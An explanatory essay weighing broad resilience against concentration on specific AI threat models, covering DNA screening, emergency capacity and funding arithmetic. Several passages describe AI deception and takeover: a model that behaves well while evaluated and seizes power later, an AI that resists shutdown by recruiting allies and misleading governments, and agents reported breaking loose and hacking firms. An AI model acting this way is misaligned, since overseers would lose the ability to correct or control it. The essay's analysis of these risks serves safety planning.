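# Whether AI safety planning should hedge broadly or concentrate on best-guess threat models

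## What the choice is and who faces it

AI safety is work to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that kill millions of people or leave humanity unable to steer its own future. Money and skilled people are scarce, so those who fund, plan or do the work have to decide how to divide their effort among possible disasters. Some would put most of it into the disasters they think are most likely or worst. Others doubt that anyone can predict which disaster will happen, and would rather build defences that help against many of them.

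Suppose a foundation has 100 million dollars to spend on reducing the risk of an AI catastrophe, and three proposals to choose from. One would fund research on detecting misaligned models, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. Another would extend the screening of synthetic DNA orders, so that companies check each order before shipping it. The last would set up a national centre to handle AI emergencies, whatever their cause. People have built or proposed something like each of these.

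### Threat models and the measures that answer them

Detection research and DNA screening are each based on a threat model, a specific account of how AI could lead to catastrophe. This account includes who or what acts, the steps they take, and the harm that results.

For detection research, the story might be one by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, summarised in *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey from DeepMind's safety team. A company trains a model with human feedback on a wide range of tasks. The model becomes a competent planner, works out that it is an AI in training and how its evaluators judge it, and behaves well for as long as humans keep control. The company then deploys many copies to automate research, and when human control weakens, the copies seize power. A reliable test for differences between a model's behaviour and its goals would interrupt this sequence partway through.

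The threat model behind DNA screening assumes a human attacker who wants to start a pandemic. The attacker gets an AI system to explain how, orders the genetic material from a commercial supplier, assembles the pathogen and releases it. Screening is meant to stop the attack at the order. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the practice from voluntary industry effort to executive and legislative action. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese newspaper account, the United States issued a policy on 5 November 2026 that will require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, who must check both the customer and the sequence.

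Both are tailored measures, defences that fit one threat model and do little against others. Checking DNA orders, for example, will not stop a model from copying itself out of a data centre. The national centre is a general measure, a defence or capacity meant to help against many threats, including ones nobody has named. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Such a centre would have to work out who would notice, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult, and what legal power would let it order a shutdown. The paper describes a government capability as an action paired with the thing a state can apply it to, such as containing a model or containing computing hardware. A centre could use the same capability in different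 crises.

Whether a measure is tailored or general is a matter of degree. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, whom 王 quotes, calls screening one tool among many and wants more resources for vaccines and hospital readiness, which would help in a pandemic whether it began in nature or in a laboratory. Those measures apply to pandemics generally but would do almost nothing against an attack on the power grid. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, treats the difference as one of method. Describing a risk by its broad features identifies widely applicable measures, such as customer identity checks, which are relevant to any deliberate misuse. Mapping the steps from hazard to harm identifies measures specific to that path.

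Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, divides a threat model into two parts in the slides for *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*. The development model explains how people come to build very powerful AI, and the risk model explains how that AI leads to catastrophe. Researchers need a risk model to know what a remedy should prevent. If they lack a development model, the remedy they design may not apply to the systems people actually build.

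The best response to a threat can also reverse depending on who is behind it. In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo notes that people usually picture terrorists using openly released AI to make bioweapons, which suggests restricting release. If states are making the weapons, they will have the AI anyway, and open release might help the defenders. DNA screening is similarly weak against states, since a state with its own laboratories doesn't need to order DNA from anyone.

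The term "threat model" comes from cybersecurity, where a threat implies an adversary. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) reserves "threat modeling" for cases with an adversary, and Chin avoids the phrase because some AI risks have no clear villain. Most AI safety writers use the term more loosely, to include catastrophes nobody intended.

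### The main families of threat

Most of the threat models that writers have proposed fall into a few families:

- Misalignment and loss of control: AI systems pursue goals that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct or stop them.
- Misuse for attack: people use AI to make biological weapons or to break into computer systems that others depend on.
- Concentration of power: a small group uses AI to gain a hold over a state or an economy that it could not otherwise have.
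- Gradual loss of human influence: no system rebels, but people hand over so many decisions that they end up unable to take them back.

Others classify the risks differently. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes, which separate biological from cyber threats and leave out gradual risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), prepared with the help of over 100 experts, uses three: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks. Chin uses six, including environmental and geopolitical risk. The choice of classification affects what counts as spreading effort. A funder who backs defences against both bioweapons and cyberattacks covers two of Mengesha and colleagues' classes but only one of those in the *International AI Safety Report*.

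### Two meanings of hedging

Concentrating means putting most effort into the one or few threat models that a planner thinks most likely or most severe. Hedging means protecting against being wrong about the threat, and people use the word for two different plans. One spreads effort over several named threats. The other pays for capacity with no particular threat in view. The foundation's options, in millions of dollars, show the difference:

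| Plan | Detecting misaligned models | DNA screening | National centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrating | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Hedging across named threats | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Hedging through general capacity | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Hedging in both senses | 35 | 35 | 30 |

A funder can divide money among specific threats without also funding an all-purpose emergency office. A director might give a misaligned model and an engineered pandemic roughly equal odds, think the two make up nearly all the danger, and doubt that such an office would cope with either. Splitting the money evenly between detection for the first and screening for the second protects this director against being wrong about which of the two arrives, but not against a different catastrophe, such as an AI-assisted coup.

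The opposite position is consistent too. A director who puts everything into the centre has not diversified in an investor's sense, because all the money goes to one institution, which may fail. But the centre might be of some use against a threat that nobody has listed. Resilience, a society's capacity to absorb, respond to and recover from harm from AI whatever its source, belongs with this second kind of hedging, as does Jamie Bernardi and co-authors' idea of societal adaptation. So two people who agree that the foundation should hedge can support entirely different projects.

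### Expected value, deep uncertainty and the next dollar

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A project with a 1 per cent chance of preventing ten million deaths, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100,000 lives saved. The probability is hard to estimate. Joseph Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI, summarised in *Threat Model Literature Review*, breaks one catastrophe scenario into six claims that must all be true, assigns each a probability, and arrives at a 5 per cent chance by 2070. Carlsmith would raise that figure by a couple of percentage points to account for catastrophes that violate the six claims.

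Under deep uncertainty, such a calculation lacks agreed inputs. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines the term as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what probabilities to use, or how to value the possible outcomes. For the foundation, people could disagree about whether training produces hidden goals at all, how likely an engineered pandemic is, and whether a lasting dictatorship would be worse than either. How far AI risk fits this description is also part of the dispute.

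Diminishing returns means that each added unit of effort on a problem achieves less than the one before. *Doing good together*, a guide from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, gives an example similar to the foundation's: the first $10 million for AI alignment research probably achieves more than an increase from $100 million to $110 million. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem receives relative to its size, and funders look for it because of diminishing returns.

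Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, combined neglectedness with importance and tractability around 2013, and Owen Cotton-Barratt later gave the combination a formal version, as EA Forum's *ITN framework* recounts. Importance is the good done by solving a given share of the problem, tractability the share that a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness the percentage increase that one more dollar represents. Multiplied together, the units cancel:

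$$\frac{\text{good}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% more resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% more resources}}{\text{dollar}} = \frac{\text{good}}{\text{dollar}}$$

The framework suits problems with diminishing returns, especially logarithmic returns, where each doubling of spending produces the same amount of progress. With logarithmic returns, an extra million is worth about ten times as much in a field that spends 10 million as in an equally important field that spends 100 million.

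### Who decides

Foundations are among the parties that face this choice, and some have already settled on a tailored measure for part of their money. For example, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) describes the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio's goal of having more than 80 per cent of DNA suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030.

AI companies decide which dangers to test their models for. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Such frameworks generally involve testing for particular dangerous capabilities. According to Chin, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour.

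Governments can require action as well as fund it. The US executive branch has required federally funded scientists to buy screened DNA, and Congress could extend the requirement to everyone else, as NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains. Governments also face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for firm evidence may leave people exposed.

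Individual researchers are allocating a career, which is much harder to split than a budget, so their own skills matter a lot. 80,000 Hours suggests that a person with medical training may still be among the best placed to work on pandemics, even if they think AI is a bigger danger.

### One funder and the whole field

A small donor and a whole field can hold the same beliefs and rightly do different things. *The one charity theorem* gives an informal proof that a small donor does best by funding only one project. Let $u(x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ be the good done when $n$ projects receive the amounts $x_1$ to $x_n$. If the donor's total gift is small and $u$ is smooth, then $u$ is approximately linear over the range the gift can reach, so the whole gift should go to the project with the highest $du/dx_i$, the most good per extra dollar. The result still holds if the donor is unsure which project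 that is, since they can use a best guess. The proof fails when the gift is large enough to lower returns, or when a project needs a known minimum sum to make progress.

As a hypothetical example, suppose that spending $D$ million dollars on detection and $S$ million on screening does $2\ln D + \ln S$ units of good. At equal spending, another dollar for detection does twice as much good as another dollar for screening. But if the field already spends 200 million dollars on detection and 50 million on screening, another million adds about $2/200 = 0.01$ units of good in detection and $1/50 = 0.02$ in screening. A donor with one million dollars should therefore give all of it to screening, even though they rate detection the more valuable field.

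The foundation with 100 million is too big for that rule. Its first 50 million should go to screening, which makes the two returns equal, and it should then divide the rest two to one in favour of detection. In total, screening gets about 67 million and detection 33 million. Someone with the same beliefs who could set the whole field's budget from scratch would give detection two thirds.

The small donor's way of reasoning treats everyone else's choices as fixed, which 80,000 Hours calls "single-player" thinking. Its alternative, a "portfolio approach", is to work out the best allocation for the whole community and then move the community towards it. The guide adds that a large foundation faces much the same problem as the community does. Giving What We Can's *should you only donate to one charity* argues that the world should try many approaches, but that each donor can still back a single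 charity if they judge it partly by what it adds to the variety of approaches being tried.

The best choice for humanity can differ widely from the best choice for one person. In *In some cases, if a problem is harder humanity should invest more in it* (2017), Robert Wiblin compares two people's views of one risk. Person A thinks each newcomer to the problem does ten times as much good as person B thinks, until the 101st, who would find nothing left to do. Person B thinks the 101st would be almost as useful as the first. B should want humanity to put perhaps 10,000 times as much into the problem as A does, but A has the stronger reason to work on it now.

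## The case for concentrating on the most likely or most severe threats

People give different reasons for putting most of the effort into one or two threats. Some think safety research can't make progress without a specific failure to study. Others think one threat is so much worse than the rest that it has to come first. Still others base their case on where effort can still change the outcome, or on how little time is left. A planner can accept any one of these reasons and reject the others.

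### Research needs a failure to study

Rohin Shah argues that threat models help researchers do useful work. According to the announcement of a talk, *Rohin Shah at the SSC Online Meetup*, a researcher with a good threat model can judge a project by how much it reduces the chance of the catastrophe the threat model describes. In Ajeya Cotra's story, for instance, the AI model behaves well as long as its evaluators are in control. More evaluations of the same kind would achieve little, but a test that works even on a model that recognises the test might achieve a lot.

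DeepMind's safety team applied this standard in *Threat Model Literature Review*, which graded threat models by how well they help researchers think of and rank projects. The team marked down Joseph Carlsmith's report for not explaining how people would come to build the dangerous systems, which makes it hard to draw concrete research questions from it. Richard Ngo's threat model did better on this count because it describes a particular kind of neural network, in which one part learns to predict the next observation and another learns to choose actions, so researchers can experiment on similar networks.

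Shah's own entry in the review is specific about the mechanism but leaves the details of training open. It treats training as a crude search that starts with random network parameters, changes them slightly, keeps the change if the network does better on the training task, and repeats this a huge number of times. Shah claims that whatever method companies use will have much the same safety properties as this search. Planning is useful for many tasks, so the search will tend to find programs that compare possible plans and choose the one that scores best on some internal measure. That measure may differ from the training task, and researchers can look for cases where it does.

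A best-guess threat model may be wrong. A key claim in Shah's slides was that the field did not yet have compelling threat models. According to the review, some of Ngo's specifics could also become outdated if machine learning develops differently, so the detail that makes a threat model testable also gives it more ways to be wrong. Defenders reply that a flawed threat model still gives research a direction, and that people find the flaws faster by working on the problem than by waiting for a perfect account.

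That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't fully justify concentrating on the most likely or most severe threats. DNA screening has a clear threat model too. Someone who agrees with Shah could split the money evenly between screening and detecting misaligned models, provided each project had its own threat model. The argument counts mainly against general measures that nobody can test, and a government can test even a general measure like emergency response by rehearsing it against invented crises.

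### Some harm is permanent

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal's Mila lab, makes the severity argument against general resilience. When a survey asked what people should do to become more resilient to AI, Krueger (2026) answered in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems, and thinks other measures may reduce the risk but not to an acceptable level.

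An AI takeover could be permanent even if humanity survived it. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the technique of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, discussed this risk in a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he defined a takeover as AI systems being in charge on Earth, with anyone who wanted to stop them having as little chance as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in the process. Even if they did not, a takeover would be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". Survivors of a pandemic or a cyberattack can rebuild and prepare better for the next one, but people who survive a takeover may never get that chance.

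A less likely threat can matter more if it is severe enough. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover has a 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people, and an engineered pandemic has a 50 per cent chance of killing ten million. The expected deaths are 80 million for the takeover and 5 million for the pandemic. The gap is much bigger if we also count the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries.

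An AI takeover might also defeat the general measures that work in other emergencies. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning that an AI system resisting a shutdown could recruit human allies and exploit their disagreements. Ordinary people might not be able to tell whether the AI was causing the trouble or the government was abusing its powers. An emergency centre that copes well with floods and viruses could still fail against an opponent that works to mislead it.

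But even if a threat is severe, the work a planner chooses may not reduce it. Christiano, for example, rates the danger very high but is unsure about the remedies. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at almost everything. He hopes that AI systems will work out the solution themselves as they improve. In the example above, a project that cut the takeover risk by a thousandth would save 80,000 lives in expectation, while one that cut the pandemic risk by a tenth would save 500,000. Someone who shares Krueger's view can reply that cutting the takeover risk by only one part in 160 would do as much good as the pandemic project. The planner would still need evidence that the takeover project could achieve even that small a reduction.

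Work on one severe threat can also make another worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse. An AI system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do harm. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and recommend making systems robust, controlling what they can do, and above all governing them well. A funder who put everything into alignment would be relying on others to address misuse.

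More than one threat would also qualify as most severe. A permanent dictatorship enabled by AI would be irreversible too, as would a slow handover of decisions that people could never take back. Krueger worries about a slow handover as well as a sudden takeover, and a ban on more powerful systems would address both. A funder who prefers research to a ban would still have to choose between the two threats.

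### Where effort can change the outcome

Sometimes a less likely future is more worth planning for than the most likely one. Extra research on alignment adds little if ordinary care turns out to be enough to align AI systems, or if nobody could solve the problem in the time available. Some people who write about AI strategy argue that effort should go to the scenarios in which human choices make the most difference, which they call "affectable worlds".

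A planner who reasons this way compares projects by their expected value across all possible worlds. The table gives invented figures for two planners, an optimist and a pessimist, choosing between alignment research and a campaign to halt the development of superintelligence. The last two columns give the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, in percentage points.

| How hard alignment is | Optimist's probability | Pessimist's probability | Cut from research | Cut from campaign |
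|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary care is enough | 50% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| It takes a special effort | 30% | 15% | 4 | 1 |
| Nobody can solve it in time | 20% | 80% | 0 | 2 |

For the optimist, research is worth $0.3 \times 4 = 1.2$ points and the campaign is worth $0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 = 0.7$. The optimist therefore funds research, even though research does nothing in the most likely world. For the pessimist, research is worth 0.6 points and the campaign 1.75, so the pessimist funds the campaign, despite reasoning in the same way as the optimist and agreeing about what each project would achieve in each world.

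Shah is closer to the optimist. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he called catastrophic misalignment plausible enough to justify "a significant amount of effort", but found no compelling argument that it would happen by default. One reason was that companies were then using reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, on tasks lasting a week at most. He expected this to teach models to pursue short-term rewards rather than ambitious long-term goals.

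The last two columns are the weak point, because a planner has even less evidence for them than for the probabilities, and people tend to overrate their own projects. If research cut the risk by 2 points in the middle row instead of 4, its value to the optimist would fall to 0.6 and the campaign would rank higher. The table also leaves out harms, such as the delay to AI's benefits if a halt were imposed in a world where ordinary care was enough. The best reply is that every budget relies on guesses like these, and writing them down at least lets other people challenge them. But the method doesn't inherently favour tailored measures. Someone who thinks a national emergency centre would help in all three worlds can add a column for it.

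### Slow measures may come too late

Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that Christiano told the Toronto audience there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to Wells, Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. A few days later he told Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly more than 10 per cent if developers proceeded at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path.

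If that is roughly right, a measure that takes ten years to build is worth little, and new institutions and stronger hospitals are slow to set up. Google DeepMind's safety plan, written before these statements, already allows for short timelines. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030, so they want an "anytime" approach that the company can put in place quickly if it has to. They favour measures that fit easily into its existing training process over methods that might offer firmer guarantees but arrive too late.

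Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July, and that OpenAI did not begin to admit this until the end of July. They campaign against superintelligence, and the incidents fell far short of a takeover. But if their account is right, a response that depended on public knowledge would have started more than two months after the agents began breaking loose.

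Short timelines are a problem for slow tailored measures too, including treaties and long research programmes. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano thinks AI companies should stop improving their training algorithms until their security is good enough to prevent theft. This is what he most wants done soon, and it is neither a treaty nor a long research programme. He expects fixing security to take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admits that few people share his view. He is concerned about takeover, because if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its work and race ahead. But better security would also keep dangerous models away from criminals, so the measure helps against misuse as well.

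Christiano's figures also leave more room for slow measures than they seem to. Even at full speed, a roughly 50% chance of takeover within three years leaves about a 50% chance of no takeover in that time, and a centre that took two years to set up would by then be running. Shah expects a longer wait, with years rather than months between the first automation of AI research and any explosive growth. Those who believe in short timelines can answer that planners should prepare for the early danger first, because if it doesn't come they will have time for the rest. This argument works for measures that can wait, but not for an institution that takes five years to build and may be needed in six, since work on it has to start now.

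### Concentrators disagree about the target

Google DeepMind's plan covers two of the four areas of risk that Shah and colleagues identify, misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes, such as an AI that runs a power grid and burns out a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. Mistakes involve no adversary, so Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering to work about as well as it does against human error. The plan also leaves out structural risks, which arise from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, where changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm. These risks often need individual remedies, such as new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. The plan postpones some dangers that are more speculative, including new risks from superintelligence.

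DeepMind leaves out structural risks because of what an AI company can do, not because of how likely or severe the risks are. A government or foundation can help build institutions, so it can't simply copy DeepMind's list. Shah told Wiblin that if he had to change careers, one of his top two choices would be finding ways to speed up AI governance. DeepMind's list is also less narrow than it looks. The company includes monitoring and access limits in its defences against both misuse and misalignment, since a malicious user and an untrustworthy model pose some of the same problems.

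The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI (2025) says it worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022, then turned to warning about the danger. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which a MIRI co-founder wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem". MIRI's projected budget for 2026 was about $8 million, including $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research. The research figure includes most of its governance work, and MIRI still supports a small amount of alignment research. In May, MIRI (2026) restated its view that if anyone builds superhuman AI using present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe.

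In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts the kind of treaty MIRI has in mind, which would halt dangerous advances in AI until development can go ahead without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. If it worked, the treaty would hold off several threats, even though MIRI reached it by concentrating on one. But it depends on rival governments agreeing and complying. The case for attempting it is also weaker for anyone who, like Shah, doubts that misalignment is the default, or who, like Kraus, thinks the argument rests on unsettled questions.

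Steven Byrnes has worked since 2019 on the same main threat model, which involves a different kind of AI from today's large language models (Byrnes, 2026, *My AGI safety research*). He thinks human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm centred on the brain's cortex, and that this algorithm is more powerful than those models. If he is right, much current safety research studies the wrong kind of system, but his own work may matter little if he is wrong. He has no more faith in hedging broadly, and opens his review with a joke that compares "robustly positive" interventions to mythical animals.

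Even people who agree that the threat is AI takeover disagree about what to do. Alexander (2026) contrasts two plans in *Against SURA*. The first is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. The second is for a world where the race continues. The leading companies that care about alignment would use their lead, perhaps a few months, for alignment research with the most advanced systems available, and would release superintelligence only just before a less careful rival would. The two plans can conflict, because some supporters of a pause want safety-minded staff to quit the AI companies, but the second plan depends on those people staying.

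Alexander recalls that until about 2023 the AI safety community thought a pause unlikely and prepared for the backup plan. It then became more hopeful about a pause, and Alexander now thinks it has become too hopeful, with some people ready to give up the backup plan for almost no gain. When a whole field changes its views together, its members can all make the same mistake. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Ngo remarks that the speakers at one event disagreed about a lot but all treated misuse and misalignment as separate risks, and he suggests dropping the distinction. If Ngo is right, DeepMind's plan has the same flaw as nearly everyone else's.

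Shah told Wiblin that opinion in the field had shifted on adding alignment research to the text that models learn from. Two or three years earlier, people liked the idea because models could then help with that research. Now the prevailing opinion is closer to the opposite, because such text might teach a model to play a malicious AI or show it which safeguards to evade. The idea was easy to drop because nobody had made a binding commitment to it. DeepMind's plan relies on similar corrections. Shah and colleagues assume that AI abilities will grow without sudden jumps relative to the effort put in, which lets them find wrong assumptions by testing as they go. But they also think AI could soon speed up its own development, which would leave very little time to notice and fix a mistake.

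## The case for general resilience

Google DeepMind's plan relies on researchers noticing a wrong assumption in time to fix it. Another approach is to build defences that stay useful even if planners have misjudged the threat. Its supporters agree on little else. Some expect AI to change society over decades, while others think it could do so within ten years. Several of their "general" programmes consist mostly of defences against specific threats.

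### Broad and targeted efforts

The debate predates today's AI systems. In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued that the effects of our actions over the next millions or billions of years matter most. He distinguished between targeted and broad attempts to influence that future. Targeted attempts aim at a specific effect, such as stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth. Broad attempts, such as improving education for talented young people, rely on benefits that nobody can foresee. Beckstead wrote that no one knew where the best opportunities lay between these extremes.

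Beckstead took broad efforts seriously because many lasting changes are unpredictable. Nobody could have foreseen the long-term effects of Jesus's life, for example. Anyone who hopes to cause small, lasting improvements may therefore do best to improve education, science or politics in general. For extinction, however, he thought it reasonable to identify the largest specific risks and look for the best ways to reduce them. His argument for broad efforts is therefore weakest for the worst catastrophes that AI might cause.

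In a July 2013 talk, *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future*, Beckstead (2013) described a choice between working on specific pivotal challenges and improving humanity's capacity to deal with a wide range of them. According to the EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, a common argument for the broad approach is that it seems to have a better historical record. But that record comes from a time when no technology could take over human decisions. If superintelligent AI will determine the long-term future, improving schools is an indirect way to influence it. Supporters of the broad approach reply that better-educated and better-governed people would also handle AI better, although Beckstead admitted that no one knew how far such effects reach.

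### Restriction gets harder as AI spreads

More recent proposals deal with AI directly. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) starts from the falling cost of training models. By one estimate, the computing that OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost at least $4.6 million. In 2022 a company called Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for about 10 per cent of that price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A government that wanted to stop a particular ability from spreading would have to supervise more and more small developers, and eventually perhaps individuals. Rules that cover only the most advanced models at any given time may remain workable for longer, but older abilities would still spread.

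Bernardi and colleagues add that small teams can cheaply remove a model's safeguards if they have its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Restrictions also block good uses. A model that refuses questions about viruses is less useful to medical students as well as to terrorists.

They propose adaptation, which means reducing the expected harm from an AI capability once it exists and people have access to it. They divide the path to harm into five steps: someone develops the capability, others get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions and model safeguards act on the first two steps, while adaptation acts on the other three through avoidance, defence and remedy.

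One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a city's power grid. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or less attractive, for instance through international agreements to track down and prosecute attackers. Defence is meant to keep the power on if the group attacks anyway. Grid operators could use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software, and warn each other about new methods of attack. Remedy is meant to limit the damage if the power fails. Hospitals could have backup generators, engineers could practise restarting the grid, and a compensation scheme could spread the cost. The generators would help in any blackout, whereas the threat of prosecution only deters people a court can reach.

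A society has to keep adapting as AI changes, so Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best responses in place and measure how well they work.

They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. The first step produces a threat model, so even a resilient society has to make best guesses about what will go wrong. Its resilience is general because it can revise those guesses and build new defences. If the foundation with 100 million dollars paid only for hospital generators, it would be preparing for blackouts, whereas analysts and a system for reporting AI incidents might alert people to a threat nobody had expected.

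In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, a shorter account for general readers, Bernardi uses road safety as a precedent. Deaths rose as motor vehicles spread, but began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and changing attitudes to drink-driving all helped. But by then cars had been in mass production for more than half a century, and no single crash could stop society from learning from the rest, whereas AI could spread much faster and do irreversible harm.

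Bernardi and colleagues accept both points. They warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some damage could become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly. In another of their examples, institutions have handed too many important decisions to AI, and one proposed remedy is for government agencies to remove harmful AI decision-makers from critical roles. This could only work if people still controlled the agencies.

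They reply that adaptation should complement restrictions on AI, not replace them. For example, they want companies to release advanced models in stages so that society has more time to prepare. Adaptation therefore depends partly on the same kind of control they expect to weaken. But even a short delay is useful if people spend it strengthening their defences.

### Policies that work whoever is right

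In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations are slow to change how they work. They also expect people to stay in control of AI, but they want policies that would still make sense if these predictions were wrong.

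Narayanan and Kapoor expect experts to go on disagreeing about AI's future, and don't think probabilities can resolve the disagreement. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate odds from the cards in the deck, but there is no comparable basis for estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe. Estimates are therefore personal judgements, and they often differ by orders of magnitude. Compromise may not work either, because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help to contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that policymakers should prefer measures that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them turn out to be false.

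They think three groups of resilience measures meet this standard, and call them "no regret" policies. The broadest protects the foundations of democracy, such as a free press. The second improves the ability to respond, for example by bringing more technical experts into government. The third includes early-warning systems, defences against known AI risks and legal protection for whistleblowers. A fourth group, which includes releasing models openly, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

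A harmless policy can still be a poor use of money. If a foundation gave a million dollars to local newspapers and a misaligned AI then seized power, it would have reason to regret not funding detection research instead. The standard rules out some policies but doesn't rank those that remain. It suits governments better than private donors, because a government has to justify its policies to citizens who disagree, while a donor can act on one view of the future.

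In another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan responded to the writer Derek Thompson, who thought AI dangerous enough to justify "extraordinary" rules against releasing some products. They object to three features of such rules. The rules restrict people because of expected harm rather than harm that has already happened. They burden people who aren't directly responsible, such as companies whose products criminals misuse. And they bypass normal lawmaking, for example through emergency declarations. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more of these features a rule has, the stronger the justification it needs.

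Kapoor and Narayanan also doubt that governments could stop dangerous AI abilities from spreading. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, international inspectors, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, even though bomb-makers need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Export controls on chips may be reasonable, but in their view widely available models are at most months behind the best ones. To keep abilities from spreading, governments would have to license new models and restrict access to existing ones, and these measures would have to become more demanding as AI improved.

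Proponents would rather spend the effort on resilience. Against cyberattacks, they want AI-assisted security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they want better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Most of these measures are tailored to specific threats, but they all work outside the AI model, so they still help if an attacker uses a stolen model or no AI at all.

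The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the prediction of slow change. Narayanan and Kapoor had cited the slow spread of advanced prediction software in areas such as medicine. The paper replies that the most eager users set the pace, and cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors already used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. It predicts that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years and continue until it is far more capable than people.

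Ordinary precautions would then fail. The AI Futures Project borrows a computer security joke that a good password will probably protect you from ordinary criminals, but nothing will protect you from Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. The best defence against such an opponent is to avoid making it an enemy, which for AI means getting alignment right.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defenders have advantages of their own, because they can examine the inside of an AI system, use other AI to detect deception, and put several layers of protection between the system and anything important. They point to some precedent in computer security, where automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. The tools were free to everyone, but defenders could use them better because they had deeper access to their own systems. This precedent is encouraging if attackers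 and defenders have similar tools, but it is much weaker evidence about an AI system far more capable than anything the defenders have.

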